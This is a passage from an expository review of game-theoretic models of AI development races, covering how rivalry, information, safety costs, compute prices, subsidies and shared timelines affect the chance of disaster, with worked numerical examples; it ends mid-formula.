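A simplified game with invented numbers shows when a state that is behind will gamble. Payoffs are those of the 2013 model. If the state waits, it wins safely with probability w and its rival wins safely otherwise, so waiting is worth 1 − e(1 − w). If it deploys now, it wins with probability a and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise nothing happens and it goes back to waiting. The rival waits throughout. Deploying now is better if

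a + (1 − a − d)(1 − e(1 − w)) > 1 − e(1 − w),

which simplifies to

e(1 − w) > d/(a + d).

The left side is what the state expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is the share of disasters among the outcomes that settle the race.

| State's position | Wins if it deploys now (a) | Disaster if it deploys now (d) | Wins if it waits (w) | Deploys if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, with weak technology | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.89 |
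| Behind, with usable technology | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.44 |
| Level with its rival | 30% | 5% | 50% | 0.29 |

At an enmity of 0.35, the laggard waits while it is behind and deploys once it has caught up, so catching up raises the danger. At 0.6, a laggard with usable technology deploys straight away, with a 20 percent chance of disaster. Catching up would lower that chance to 5 percent, because the laggard would understand the technology better.

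Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach the same conclusions in their fuller model. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader, the laggard cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A leader that expects this may also have reason to deploy early, since a quick win ends the danger from its rival.

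There is some evidence that people take more risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments on contests in which participants took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took more of the prize. The effect varied with the rules and the participants. In their own experiment, described earlier, trailing was only weakly linked to unsafe choices. None of these studies involved governments.

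Risk compensation returns when a state can choose which version of a technology to deploy. If two level states have an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth 0.7. The tame version has the chances in the last row of the table and is worth 0.755. A powerful version wins half the time but causes a disaster 20 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.71. A state that deploys therefore chooses the tame one. If researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 12 percent, its worth rises to 0.766. The state switches to it, and the risk it takes rises from 5 to 12 percent. With an enmity of 0.9, the state would have used the powerful version from the start, and the same research would have reduced the risk from 20 to 12 percent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe similarly find that when states aren't deploying the riskiest technologies, compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer.

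These results give outsiders no simple rule about whether to help a laggard. Helping it catch up may lead it to take fewer risks if it was desperate, but may bring it back into the race if it had given up. A pact can avoid part of this problem. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager analyse a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides prefer to keep the deal even without enforcement.

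### Why a decisive race makes information dangerous

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, each state knows how far ahead or behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that knowing this increases the danger only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is high enough.

The reason is how much a state gains from a small cut in safety. If its chance of winning is P, a cut of ε raises that chance by about mP(1 − P)ε. Two states that know they are equally capable each have P = 1/2, so the cut adds mε/4. At equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of 2/(em), or total safety if 2/(em) is more than 1, so they are almost completely reckless when m is 50.

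States that can't see the gap must average over all the gaps there might be. If m is high, a small cut matters only when the two are almost exactly level, which is rare, but then it decides the race. If m is lower, the cut matters over a wider range of gaps but counts for less in each. These two changes largely cancel out until m becomes quite small. The table compares both situations for e = 0.9 and µ = 1, where the states in the last two columns know nothing about either capability:

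| Decisiveness (m) | Gain in chance of winning per unit of safety cut, known to be level | Safety level | Gain per unit, gap unknown | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states that know only their own capability also react slowly when m falls. So as luck matters more, the danger from states that know they are close in capability shrinks quickly, and at some point the restraint of states that know they are far apart outweighs it. The danger from close states is greatest in the 2013 model, which leaves out luck.

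When states have no information or know only their own capability, a more decisive race is always riskier, unless the risk is zero. With public information, risk in the simulations rises sharply with decisiveness (m), then falls slightly once m is above about 20. As m approaches 0, cutting corners achieves nothing and every state chooses total safety.

Nobody has measured m for AI or for any past race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is hard to quantify. They treat a state's confidence in quick progress as a sign that it believes the race is decisive. On this reading, exaggerated claims about how soon a technology will arrive can be dangerous, because a state that believes them sees more to gain from neglecting safety.

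They add two nuclear examples to the missile and space races. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not tried, and the size of the existing arsenals is public. This fits the prediction that states will not race when they know they are far behind. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases also have other explanations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology and risk retaliation if they break the treaty, and it isn't obvious which of South Africa's neighbours could have raced against it.

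Secrecy looks worse when a race lasts long enough for rivals to respond to each other. Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 game, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace. A firm that can't see what its rival has built may be unable to tell restraint from a secret advance. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, states choose their safety levels only once, so openness can't help them keep an agreement.

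### When the loser's precautions also count

Real races often involve many tests, and a competitor that eventually loses may have run dangerous ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues represent this by replacing the winner's safety level with a weighted average, γ times the winner's level plus (1 − γ) times the loser's. In the 2013 model γ is 1, so only the winner's level counts. At γ = 0.5, both states' levels count equally.

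With no information and a fully decisive race between two states, the equilibrium safety level is

s = µ(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e))/(2e).

For e = 0.8 and µ = 1, safety is 0.625 when only the winner's precautions matter and 0.375 when both states' precautions matter equally, so the risk of disaster rises from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. Each state takes fewer precautions because it gets less of the benefit from them, as with any public good. When states know their own capabilities, the risk also grows because the loser is usually weaker and less careful than the winner.

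With the same values, the teams instead became more careful in the earlier calculation, where each of two AIs could independently cause a disaster. The results differ because, under the weighted-average rule for disaster, each state controls only part of a single risk, and its rival's care partly offsets its own carelessness.

The rule that fits AI depends on how a disaster would happen. If two laboratories each run a system that could escape human control, the failures are closer to independent. If both contribute methods or components to the system the winner deploys, an average may fit better, and each laboratory's precautions then protect its rival's system as well as its own.

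## Models in which safety and performance help each other

Most race models assume that care makes a developer slower or less competitive. A LessWrong commenter questioned this assumption in 2017, thinking of computer systems in which programs bring in further programs on their own. Careless design lets useless and malicious programs thrive in such a system and lets outsiders subvert it. A team building AI this way would have to solve part of the safety problem just to make it work.

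This conjecture covers only one kind of design, and only the precautions that a working system needs. A system could do its everyday job well and still be dangerous in rare situations that nobody tested. But the idea is easy to add to the 2013 model and changes the results a good deal.

### The safety tax as a parameter

The performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe is its safety tax. The 2013 formula, p = c − s, fixes the tax at one unit of performance for each unit of safety. Writing

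p = c − κs

instead makes the tax a parameter, κ (the Greek letter kappa). The calculations that follow are illustrations that do not come from Armstrong and colleagues, and they cover the case in which no team knows any team's capability.

As noted earlier, changing the rate at which safety reduces performance is equivalent to rescaling µ. Here µ/κ takes the place of µ, so each of n teams chooses

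s = µ/(κen),

or total safety if that is more than 1. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 when κ is 1, about 0.67 when κ is 0.75, and total when κ is 0.5 or less. Five teams choose total safety only if κ is at most 0.2, and a hundred teams only if it is at most 0.01. However small the tax, enough rivals can make the race dangerous.

If κ is zero or negative, total safety is the best choice for any number of rivals. A team that moves to total safety never lowers its performance, so it still wins every race it would have won and perhaps some others. Each time it wins, it gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. If it still loses, its own safety level makes no difference.

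The commenter's claim was that teams must be safe "at least in some regards", which suggests that some precautions help and others hurt. A simple formula with this property is

p = c + s − s².

Raising safety from 0 to 0.5 adds a quarter of a unit of performance, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 takes that quarter away again. A tiny cut, ε, from a safety level above 0.5 therefore raises performance by (2s − 1)ε, so 2s − 1 takes the place of κ and the equilibrium condition becomes

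s(2s − 1) = µ/(en).

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, s is about 0.81. The table gives the risk of disaster under four formulas for performance, with the same values of e and µ:

| Teams | c − s (2013) | c − s/2 | c + s − s² | c (safety is free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 19% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 35% | 0 |
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 45% | 0 |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 49% | 0 |

Halving the performance penalty for safety makes a race between a few teams safe but barely helps when there are many. If performance is instead c + s − s², where c is capability and s is safety, more rivals still add to the risk. But competition never pushes safety below 0.5, because a team that cut its precautions further would have a worse system as well as a more dangerous one.

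The value of 0.5 comes from the formula, in which performance peaks at that safety level. In general, as competition grows, teams move towards the safety level they would choose if they cared only about performance. If performance peaked at a safety level of 0.1, as it does with c + 0.2s − s², the risk would be 63 percent with five teams and would approach 90 percent as more joined. If it peaked at 0.9, as it does with c + 1.8s − s², five teams would choose total safety, and no number of teams could push the risk above 10 percent. The commenter's point therefore limits the risk, and the limit depends on how many of the precautions that prevent disaster also make a system work better.

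As in the 2013 model, every team would be better off if all of them chose total safety. In the two-team race with c + s − s², each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.40 to 0.5.

### Buying safety and performance with the same compute

Jensen and colleagues replace the fixed capabilities of the 2013 model with computing power, or compute, which each developer buys at a price r per unit. A developer spends X_s units on safety and X_p on performance, which produce

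p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here A and B measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β measure how well each scales. If α is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much safety compute to double s, the odds of avoiding disaster.

The exponent θ links performance to safety. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves the odds that it is safe, unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is −1, doubling performance doubles the odds that the system is safe. Jensen and colleagues describe a high θ as a large safety tax, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had used the term for the extra cost of an AI system that shares human values over an equivalent one that doesn't. Even when θ is 0, safety carries another kind of tax, because compute spent on it can't be used for performance.

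They chose these power laws because experiments had found that neural network performance grows this way with compute, but they had much less evidence about safety.

The race is a lottery in which a developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. A developer with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three, whereas in the 2013 model it would always win. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the others get 0. After a disaster, every developer loses d. Each developer also pays for its compute. Apart from the cost of compute, these payoffs match those of the 2013 model with an enmity of 1/(1 + d).

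Jensen and colleagues solve the game under both disaster rules. If two developers each have 3 to 1 odds of being safe, the chance of a safe outcome is 75 percent when only the winner can cause a disaster, and 56 percent (3/4 × 3/4) when either developer can and their risks are independent.

When developers' risks are independent, each developer's precautions are a public good, because everyone benefits from them but only that developer bears the burden. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a page that builds up the model in steps, gives an example with two invented companies, ShallowMind and ClosedAI. Each can take an action that triples its payoff but has a 50 percent chance of leaving both with nothing. If neither takes it, each gets 1. If only one does, it expects 1.5 and the other expects 0.5. If both do, each expects 0.75. Both take the risk, because each expects more by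 doing so whatever the other chooses.

The full model has no simple algebraic solution, so Jensen and colleagues find equilibria by computer. The program starts with a guess at each developer's spending, calculates each developer's best response to the others' latest spending, and repeats until nobody's spending changes. The method isn't guaranteed to converge, but they report that it works well in practice. The claims below rest on solutions at selected parameter values, so they could fail at others.

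### When dearer compute makes AI safer

The first claim is that when two identical developers face the same price for compute, a safe outcome becomes more likely as that price rises if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of a safe outcome change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α is greater than θβ, the extra safety spending raises the odds more than the higher performance lowers them, so larger projects are safer. Larger projects are more dangerous if α is less than θβ. When the price of compute rises, developers buy less of it for both purposes, and the effect on safety depends on which case holds.

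The paper's introduction reverses the condition, stating that a higher price helps if safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending. This must be a mistake, because the claim itself, the accompanying graph and *Safety and performance with competing managers* all give θ > α/β.

An example with invented numbers confirms the direction. Suppose two developers face independent risks, with α = β = 0.5, A = 3, B = 1 and d = 0, so the threshold for θ is 1. The price of compute rises from 0.01 to 0.04:

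| θ | Effect on safety odds of doubling all spending | Risk at a price of 0.01 | Risk at a price of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | × 2 | 14% | 33% |
| 0 | × 1.41 | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | no change | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 37% | 33% |

The rows show how risk responds to price, but not which value of θ is safest, because that comparison depends on the units used to measure performance.

At θ = 0, the equilibrium condition in this example is (1 + s)³ = A²/(4r). This does not depend on B, so better methods for improving performance leave safety unchanged. *Safety and performance with competing managers* reports the same pattern and attributes it to competition. If one developer put its savings into safety, its rival would benefit equally from the safety and could use its own savings to win. Better safety methods (a higher A) raise both safety and performance, because the developers use part of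 the gain to improve performance. This is a mild form of the risk compensation described earlier.

The first claim supports slowing AI down by making compute expensive, but only if safety costs grow faster than performance as systems get larger. The model does not supply values for α, β or θ. Even in the bottom row of the table, a fourfold rise in price lowers the risk by only 4 percentage points. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

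### Helping one developer

A government or cloud provider could also charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues' second claim is that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, provided that a disaster would harm the developers (d > 0).

Under independent risks, this claim is too broad. If θ is positive, a rival that gives up on performance has a weak system that is easy to make safe, so the danger from it fades. If θ is 0, giving up on performance doesn't make the rival safer, and it will pay for only a limited amount of safety work. In the example above, with θ = 0, d = 1 and a price of 0.04, the rival stops when its odds of avoiding disaster reach about 4.2 to 1, so a 19 percent risk remains even with an unlimited subsidy to the other developer. With winner-only risk the problem disappears, because a developer with no chance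 of winning can't cause a disaster.

Smaller subsidies can reduce safety: unless θ is low, safety first falls as one developer's compute gets cheaper, and recovers only once its lead is very large. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* adds that a small lead can be less safe than no lead, because the laggard may trade safety for performance to catch up. Jensen and colleagues note that the recovery at very large leads depends on a prize of fixed size. If a more powerful system were worth more to its owner, even a developer with no serious rival would have a reason to spend on performance instead of safety.

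### Should a laggard catch up?

The third claim is about which of two developers should get a subsidy when one gets more performance from the same compute. In Jensen and colleagues' main example, that developer gets twice as much performance, and the subsidy halves the price of compute for whichever developer receives it.

With independent risks, it is better to help the less productive developer if θ is low and the more productive one if θ is high. With winner-only risk, it is better to help the more productive developer whenever θ is above −1. But if θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither.

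Two effects explain most of this. The first is that close rivals compete harder on performance. If a developer's chance of winning is q, a 1 percent rise in its performance raises that chance by about q(1 − q) percentage points, which is 0.25 points when the two developers are level and 0.09 when the odds are 90 to 10. Narrowing the gap therefore leads both to spend more on performance at any value of θ, but the effect on safety depends on θ. Each 1 percent of extra performance lowers a developer's safety odds by about 2 percent at θ = 2, has no effect on them at θ = 0, and raises them by 1 percent at θ = −1. Closing the gap is therefore dangerous when θ is high and does little harm when θ is low.

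The other effect is that a developer with little hope of winning has less to lose from a disaster. Its spending on safety depends on q + d, where q is the chance of winning that a disaster would destroy and d is the direct loss. When θ is low, a wide gap mainly makes the laggard careless, and under independent risks this endangers everyone. Helping the laggard catch up gives it a reason to be careful. Under winner-only risk, the laggard's carelessness matters less, and for most values of θ the subsidy does more good if it goes to the likely winner.

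The result for high θ resembles that of the 2013 model with public information, where a leader can put more effort into safety the further ahead it is. Jensen and colleagues think a high θ is probably more likely. If they are wrong, policies that keep a leader far ahead would miss a chance to make its rivals more careful.

### Which developer counts as careful?

Jensen and colleagues' fourth claim, described earlier, supports giving any help to the developer that cares most about safety, but only if the developers disagree strongly about how hard safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. In the model, both developers have the same true A, but one believes that A is higher, and each knows what the other believes.

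If the developers disagree only moderately about A, it can be better to subsidise the overconfident one. In the example, the accurate developer knows that A is 10 and its rival thinks A is somewhat higher. Cheap compute for the accurate developer puts pressure on the rival, which responds by cutting safety. The accurate developer cuts safety less when it is under pressure.

A developer could also be more careful in the sense of fearing disaster more, which the model represents as a higher d. Jensen and colleagues tried a case in which one developer had twice the d of the other. For many parameter values, subsidising the less fearful developer was safer, for much the same reason. Which developer was safer to subsidise depended on several parameters at once, including how productive safety spending was.

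The developers in these models all want to win, and they value safety because they would lose the prize, and perhaps more, in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues point out that, by contrast, a developer that cared only about safety would not use cheap compute to pressure its rivals.

### Cheaper safety is not an advantage in the race

A negative θ means that higher performance reduces the compute needed for a given level of safety. This might happen if a stronger system could help with safety research or follow instructions more reliably, and Gan's equations allow for a similar effect. But safety does not appear in the formula for performance, p = B × X_p^β, so compute used for safety does not improve a developer's chance of winning, however negative θ is. A developer that didn't mind disasters would therefore use no compute for safety at any value of θ. If θ were negative and it did use a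 little, its system might turn out fairly safe as a by-product of high performance.

In the earlier example with p = c + s − s², even a team that didn't mind disasters would choose a safety level of 0.5, because that would help it win. The LessWrong commenter described this effect.

Jensen and colleagues blur this distinction in explaining when the safety tax might be low or negative. Their example is a self-driving car, which people are unlikely to buy unless it is both capable and safe. In this example buyers reward safety, which a negative θ does not represent. To represent the car, the model would have to let safety affect who wins the contest.

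Suppose, for instance, that a developer's chance of winning depended on its share of p × s instead of p, so that customers weighed safety odds as heavily as performance. With θ = 0, a price of 0.04 and the other values used above, the risk of disaster would fall from 45 to about 30 percent. The developers would spend more on safety partly to attract customers, even if they feared disaster no more than before.

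The two cases call for different policies. If better performance makes safety cheaper but safety gives a developer no advantage in the race, publishing safety test results doesn't change its chance of winning. If customers choose by safety, publishing the results may be one of a regulator's strongest tools, because customers can't reward safety they can't see.

### Models in which safety pays

Formal models of a race in which safety helps a developer win are rare. Gan, in a review of recent work, describes competitive underinvestment in safety and the tradeoff between compute and safety as familiar mechanisms. He cites, among others, a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which splitting the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Most models in which safety is rewarded describe companies selling products, with no finishing line.

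In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the company that makes a general-purpose AI and the specialist that adapts it share revenue that rises with both safety and performance. The development cost includes a cross-term that makes it cheaper or more expensive to improve both together.

To see the effect of the cross-term, suppose a single developer earns 1 for each unit of safety and each unit of performance. Its cost is the sum of their squares plus 2x times their product, where x is the cross-term. It then chooses 1/(2(1 + x)) of both. If x is 0, that is 0.5 of each. If x is −0.5, improving one attribute makes the other cheaper to improve, and the developer chooses 1 of each. A legal minimum of 0.8 for safety would therefore raise safety when x is 0 but have no effect when x is −0.5. In the full model too, a negative cross-term can lead companies to exceed the minimum.

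Weak standards can lower safety, as described earlier, even when customers pay for it. In one version of the model, revenue depends only on safety, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.19. If a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.49, the general-purpose company does no safety work, because the specialist has to make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the general-purpose company earns 0.245, and the specialist earns almost nothing. Requiring 0.5 from the general-purpose company and 1 from the finished product raises safety to 1 and gives each company 0.25.

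*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Either the provider or an agency can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data, but each addition lowers the accident rate by less than the one before.

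An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. This gives each agency a reason to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies whose services are half-way to being interchangeable, and accident costs that fall in inverse proportion to the amount of data, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency's model gets about 53 percent more safety data than the amount that would maximise that total.

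Competition produces more safety than the industry would choose together, but adding competitors can reduce it. With more agencies, each serves fewer customers and so gains less from avoiding accidents. In the same example, safety data per agency is about 17 percent lower with five agencies than with two. With enough agencies, the provider takes over the safety work, because one investment then benefits many buyers, and safety rises again.

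In the main version of the model, the provider does not pay for accidents. It invests because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer product, but bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates, so it may invest too little. Making it liable for accidents may not help. If the law moves some of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's safety spending changes. Liability in addition to what agencies already bear makes safety more valuable, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest. The increase in the value of safety is the larger effect if more safety training can prevent most accidents.

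Minimum standards don't backfire in this model, although they do in the earlier model when a general-purpose company can leave all the work to a specialist. Tsoy attributes the difference mainly to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition between specialists. A very strict standard could still lead agencies to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model is the clearest case of competition rewarding safety, but it is very different from a race to AGI. It excludes catastrophic risks and covers ordinary mistakes that become rarer with more training data. It also assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful. Tsoy argues that companies have already chosen the best balance between safety and usefulness, and that extra data only helps them reach it. Competition between several providers changes only their fees, provided that customers find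 it hard to switch. The providers never race for a prize, so the model can't show whether a provider in a race would do the same.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that traditional models find surprisingly little connection between the number of competitors and how well liability works. This makes sense if precautions cost a fixed amount per product sold, because each company can then weigh that cost against the damages on each product, whatever its market share. But much AI safety work is research that a company must pay for before it sells anything. When more companies compete, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of that research, so the return on safety falls. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Some studies found that greater liability had little or no effect on product safety, and in some cases competition made products less safe.

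Customers can also encourage safety by refusing to use products they don't trust. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models this among users, AI creators and regulators with evolutionary game theory, the method of Han and colleagues. Safe products cost creators more, but safe development and trust can spread if governments reward regulators that do their job well and the AI isn't too risky for users. They can also spread if users base their trust on how effective the regulators are and regulation isn't too expensive.

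*Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated interactions between the same users and creators, so users can judge a creator by its past behavior, and one that sells an unsafe product may lose customers later. Stronger penalties make safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement can allow unsafe products to persist or even dominate. The threat of losing customers deters unsafe development only if users can find out that a product was unsafe and the creator still needs them afterwards. A developer that expects to win a decisive race may not need customers afterwards, and a catastrophe would leave no later round in which to punish it.

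## Models in which safety takes time and shares a budget with speed

In most of the models so far, a developer that pays for safety gets it at once. But real safety work is partly research, which takes time. Someone has to find out how to make a powerful system safe before any developer can do it, so a developer in a hurry may build an unsafe system even if it would have paid for a safe one.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simple picture of this problem. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most capable system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays ahead of the frontier. Safety research extends the range, capability research moves the frontier, and tests and forecasts show how close the two are. If the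 frontier is about to overtake the range, the developer needs "capability restraint", the ability to slow down or stop.

Competition weakens developers' restraint and makes testing less useful, since learning that a system is unsafe helps little if the developer will release it anyway. A race also leaves less time for research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI systems stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to study it, or to use it as a research assistant, before a more dangerous one replaces it.

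Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to work with, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. The halving argument partly addresses this because it compares the time spent at each level of capability. But it assumes a constant amount of safety work per month. If a race doubled spending on safety as well, researchers could do as much work on each generation in half the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead expect competition to draw people and AI labour away from safety. This is nearly a premise of their argument, since they define racing as putting speed first.

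### From a monthly danger to a probability

To calculate the probability of disaster, a model has to add up the hazard over time. As described earlier, monthly hazards that sum to a cumulative hazard H give a probability of 1 − e^(−H). At 5 percent a month for two years, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent. If the monthly hazard were half as high, H would be 0.6 and the probability 45 percent, so halving the hazard cuts the probability by much less than half when the danger is great.

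In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment is

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × speed) × e^(−S).

F measures capability, from 0 for an AI that automates machine learning engineering to 1 for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The months between these milestones are the takeoff period. h(F) is the monthly danger from having systems of that capability in use, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability, so it adds more danger per month when development is faster. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows each month that safety research continues. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later stage by about 0.36.

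### When slower development adds risk

In this equation, slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to grow but also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months. The next table illustrates this with invented dangers and Gan's rate of safety learning. In every row, capability rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent if the rise takes 18 months.

| Source of the danger | 18 months | 36 months | 72 months |
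|---|---|---|---|
| Training stronger systems | 40% | 27% | 15% |
| Systems in use, equally dangerous at every level | 40% | 46% | 48% |
| Systems in use, more dangerous as capability rises | 40% | 36% | 24% |

Slowing down reduces risk if all the danger comes from training stronger systems, because researchers know more at each step. It adds risk if all the danger comes from systems in use that are as dangerous at the start as at the end, because people are exposed to them for longer. Gan derives the same result from his equation. In the bottom row, all the danger also comes from systems in use, but waiting helps because the extra early months are fairly safe and researchers learn during them.

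In Gan's model, going slowly is worthwhile only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. If the laboratories learned nothing about safety as time passed, they would not slow down, whether they were racing or acting under a joint agreement.

### Three laboratories in a hurry

Gan models three laboratories in this setting. Each spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If there is none, one of them wins a commercial prize worth as much as everything else the three own together. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

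The starting point is a scenario, not an estimate. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the advantage of arriving early so that they choose to. What the model calculates is how far this differs from other arrangements:

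| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A lottery decides who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, chosen to suit the laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The tiny research shares can still produce a takeoff because Gan assumes that the laboratories' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months. These figures would change if computing power grew more slowly, or if laboratories needed revenue from advanced AI to pay for it.

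In this model, competition makes the laboratories less careful only by making them faster. Gan fixes their safety research at 5 percent, so competition can't reduce it. A laboratory free to choose would move the compute it uses to serve customers into safety, because serving customers adds nothing to its payoff. The model therefore can't be used to test whether competition drives safety budgets down.

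### Why they race

Gan separates the contest for the prize from the danger that each laboratory's speed imposes on the others. Together, these two factors account for the difference between 18 and 69 months.

Let V be the cumulative hazard that the industry would avoid if every laboratory took one month longer. Under a common rule, the extra month doesn't change any laboratory's chance of winning the prize, so the only loss is from receiving the rewards later, which is 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate. The rule therefore extends the takeoff as long as V is above 0.25 percent.

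A laboratory that slows down alone removes only a third of that hazard, V/3, because the other two carry on. It loses the same 0.25 percent from waiting and a further 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. It accepts the delay only if V/3 is more than 2.75 percent, which means that V must be above about 8.3 percent. In general, with N laboratories the requirement is

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

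where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage gained from each month's lead, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right side is 0.75 + 7.5, or 8.25 percent.

Removing the contest lowers the required V to 0.75 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the required V would be 2.75 percent and the chance of catastrophe 33 percent. Removing the contest from there closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The effects of the two causes multiply, so the contest's share depends on which cause the modeller removes first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65 percent.

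The contest explains less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, and most of the gap comes from laboratories ignoring the danger they pose to each other. If the chance is below about 12 percent, impatience and ignored danger are enough to push laboratories past the assumed 50 percent research share even without a contest. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, though these don't assume development at full speed.

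Gan chose the strength of the contest to match the speed he had assumed, so the exercise shows how strong the contest would have to be if laboratories behaved as they do in his model and the danger were as great. It isn't evidence that real laboratories hurry because of the prize.

### More compute for safety

Gan also raises the share of compute for safety research from 5 to 25 percent at every laboratory. If the laboratories race, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The chance is 4.1 percent with the same safety share and a common rule on speed.

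Racing laboratories lose part of the benefit by speeding up, an example of the risk compensation described earlier. Because extra safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. According to Gan's equations, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had stayed at 50 percent. The gain is also modest because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times as much compute speeds up safety learning by only about 60 percent.

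He applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The voluntary accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In the model, such measures can reduce risk, but they don't reduce what each laboratory gains from going faster.

A laboratory that slows down alone doesn't reduce the risk much either. If one of the three cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three.

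More surprisingly, laboratories in the model slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability research immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so they have no race to win. Their work all advances one shared frontier, and each laboratory takes into account the full danger of that frontier. Gan calls this an ideal case. Real laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and the model leaves out the help that publication would give foreign rivals.

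### Dividing a fixed budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms choose the safety budget that Gan holds fixed. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms can expect to gain from AGI on balance and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical number. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can make AGI safer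 when there are few firms.

A simpler model with invented numbers produces the same pattern. Suppose each of n firms has resources R. Firm i spends a share xᵢ on speed and the rest on safety, and reaches AGI at the rate R × xᵢ. If it gets there first, it causes a disaster with probability xᵢ. A safe winner gets 1, the losers of a safe race get 0, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Firms discount the future at rate r. Firm i's payoff is then

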